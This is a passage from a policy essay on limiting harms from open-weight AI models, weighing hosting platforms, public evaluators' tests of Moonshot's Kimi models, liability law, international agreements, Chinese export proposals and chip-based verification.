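Companies that distribute or run open-weight models could help protect many ordinary users by refusing to list copies with the safeguards removed, putting filters around the models they run and passing on warnings about faults. In Agarwal's audit, the outside host offered Kimi K3 without the filter that Moonshot used, which shows how much users' protection depends on these companies. But strict hosts may lose customers to lenient ones. Hosts also can't influence anyone who already has the weights, and a dangerous file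 can keep circulating by other routes after every major site has removed it.

Public evaluators can test every developer's released models by the same methods. Twelve developers would then need 12 sets of tests, rather than the 132 needed if each developer tested all the others. CAISI was already publishing evaluations of Chinese open-weight models in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, which gave defenders a short warning. But the institutes had no power to delay the release. They also need a developer's cooperation to examine models it uses only internally, and they can't test every modified copy.

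The threat of lawsuits can restrain developers that no evaluator has time to examine. A company that sells a model to businesses has contracts, assets and a reputation to protect, so it has reason to fix faults that harm its customers. Liability works less well when a criminal uses a modified copy of a free model. The victim would have to identify the model, show that the original developer was careless and show that the carelessness contributed to the harm. If the developer has no assets in the victim's country, winning may achieve nothing. A court could more easily hold a business responsible for the model it chose to install, which would give businesses a reason to ask for audits.

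Governments can regulate developers in their own countries, and agreements between states could apply the same rules to Chinese and American companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications. Under such an agreement, a government could support wide access to existing models and still oppose training much stronger ones.

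In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, a concern the United States shares. The proposal's effect would depend heavily on whether officials counted publishing model weights as an export.

An agreement would not bind countries that stayed out of it, and nobody could recall the models already on private computers. Its members would need a way to detect secret training. Toner thinks security features built into AI chips are a promising way to verify an agreement between the United States and China, though they need much more technical work. Inspectors would find a large data centre much more easily than a small one, so the agreement would be hardest to enforce for abilities that had already become cheap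 to develop.
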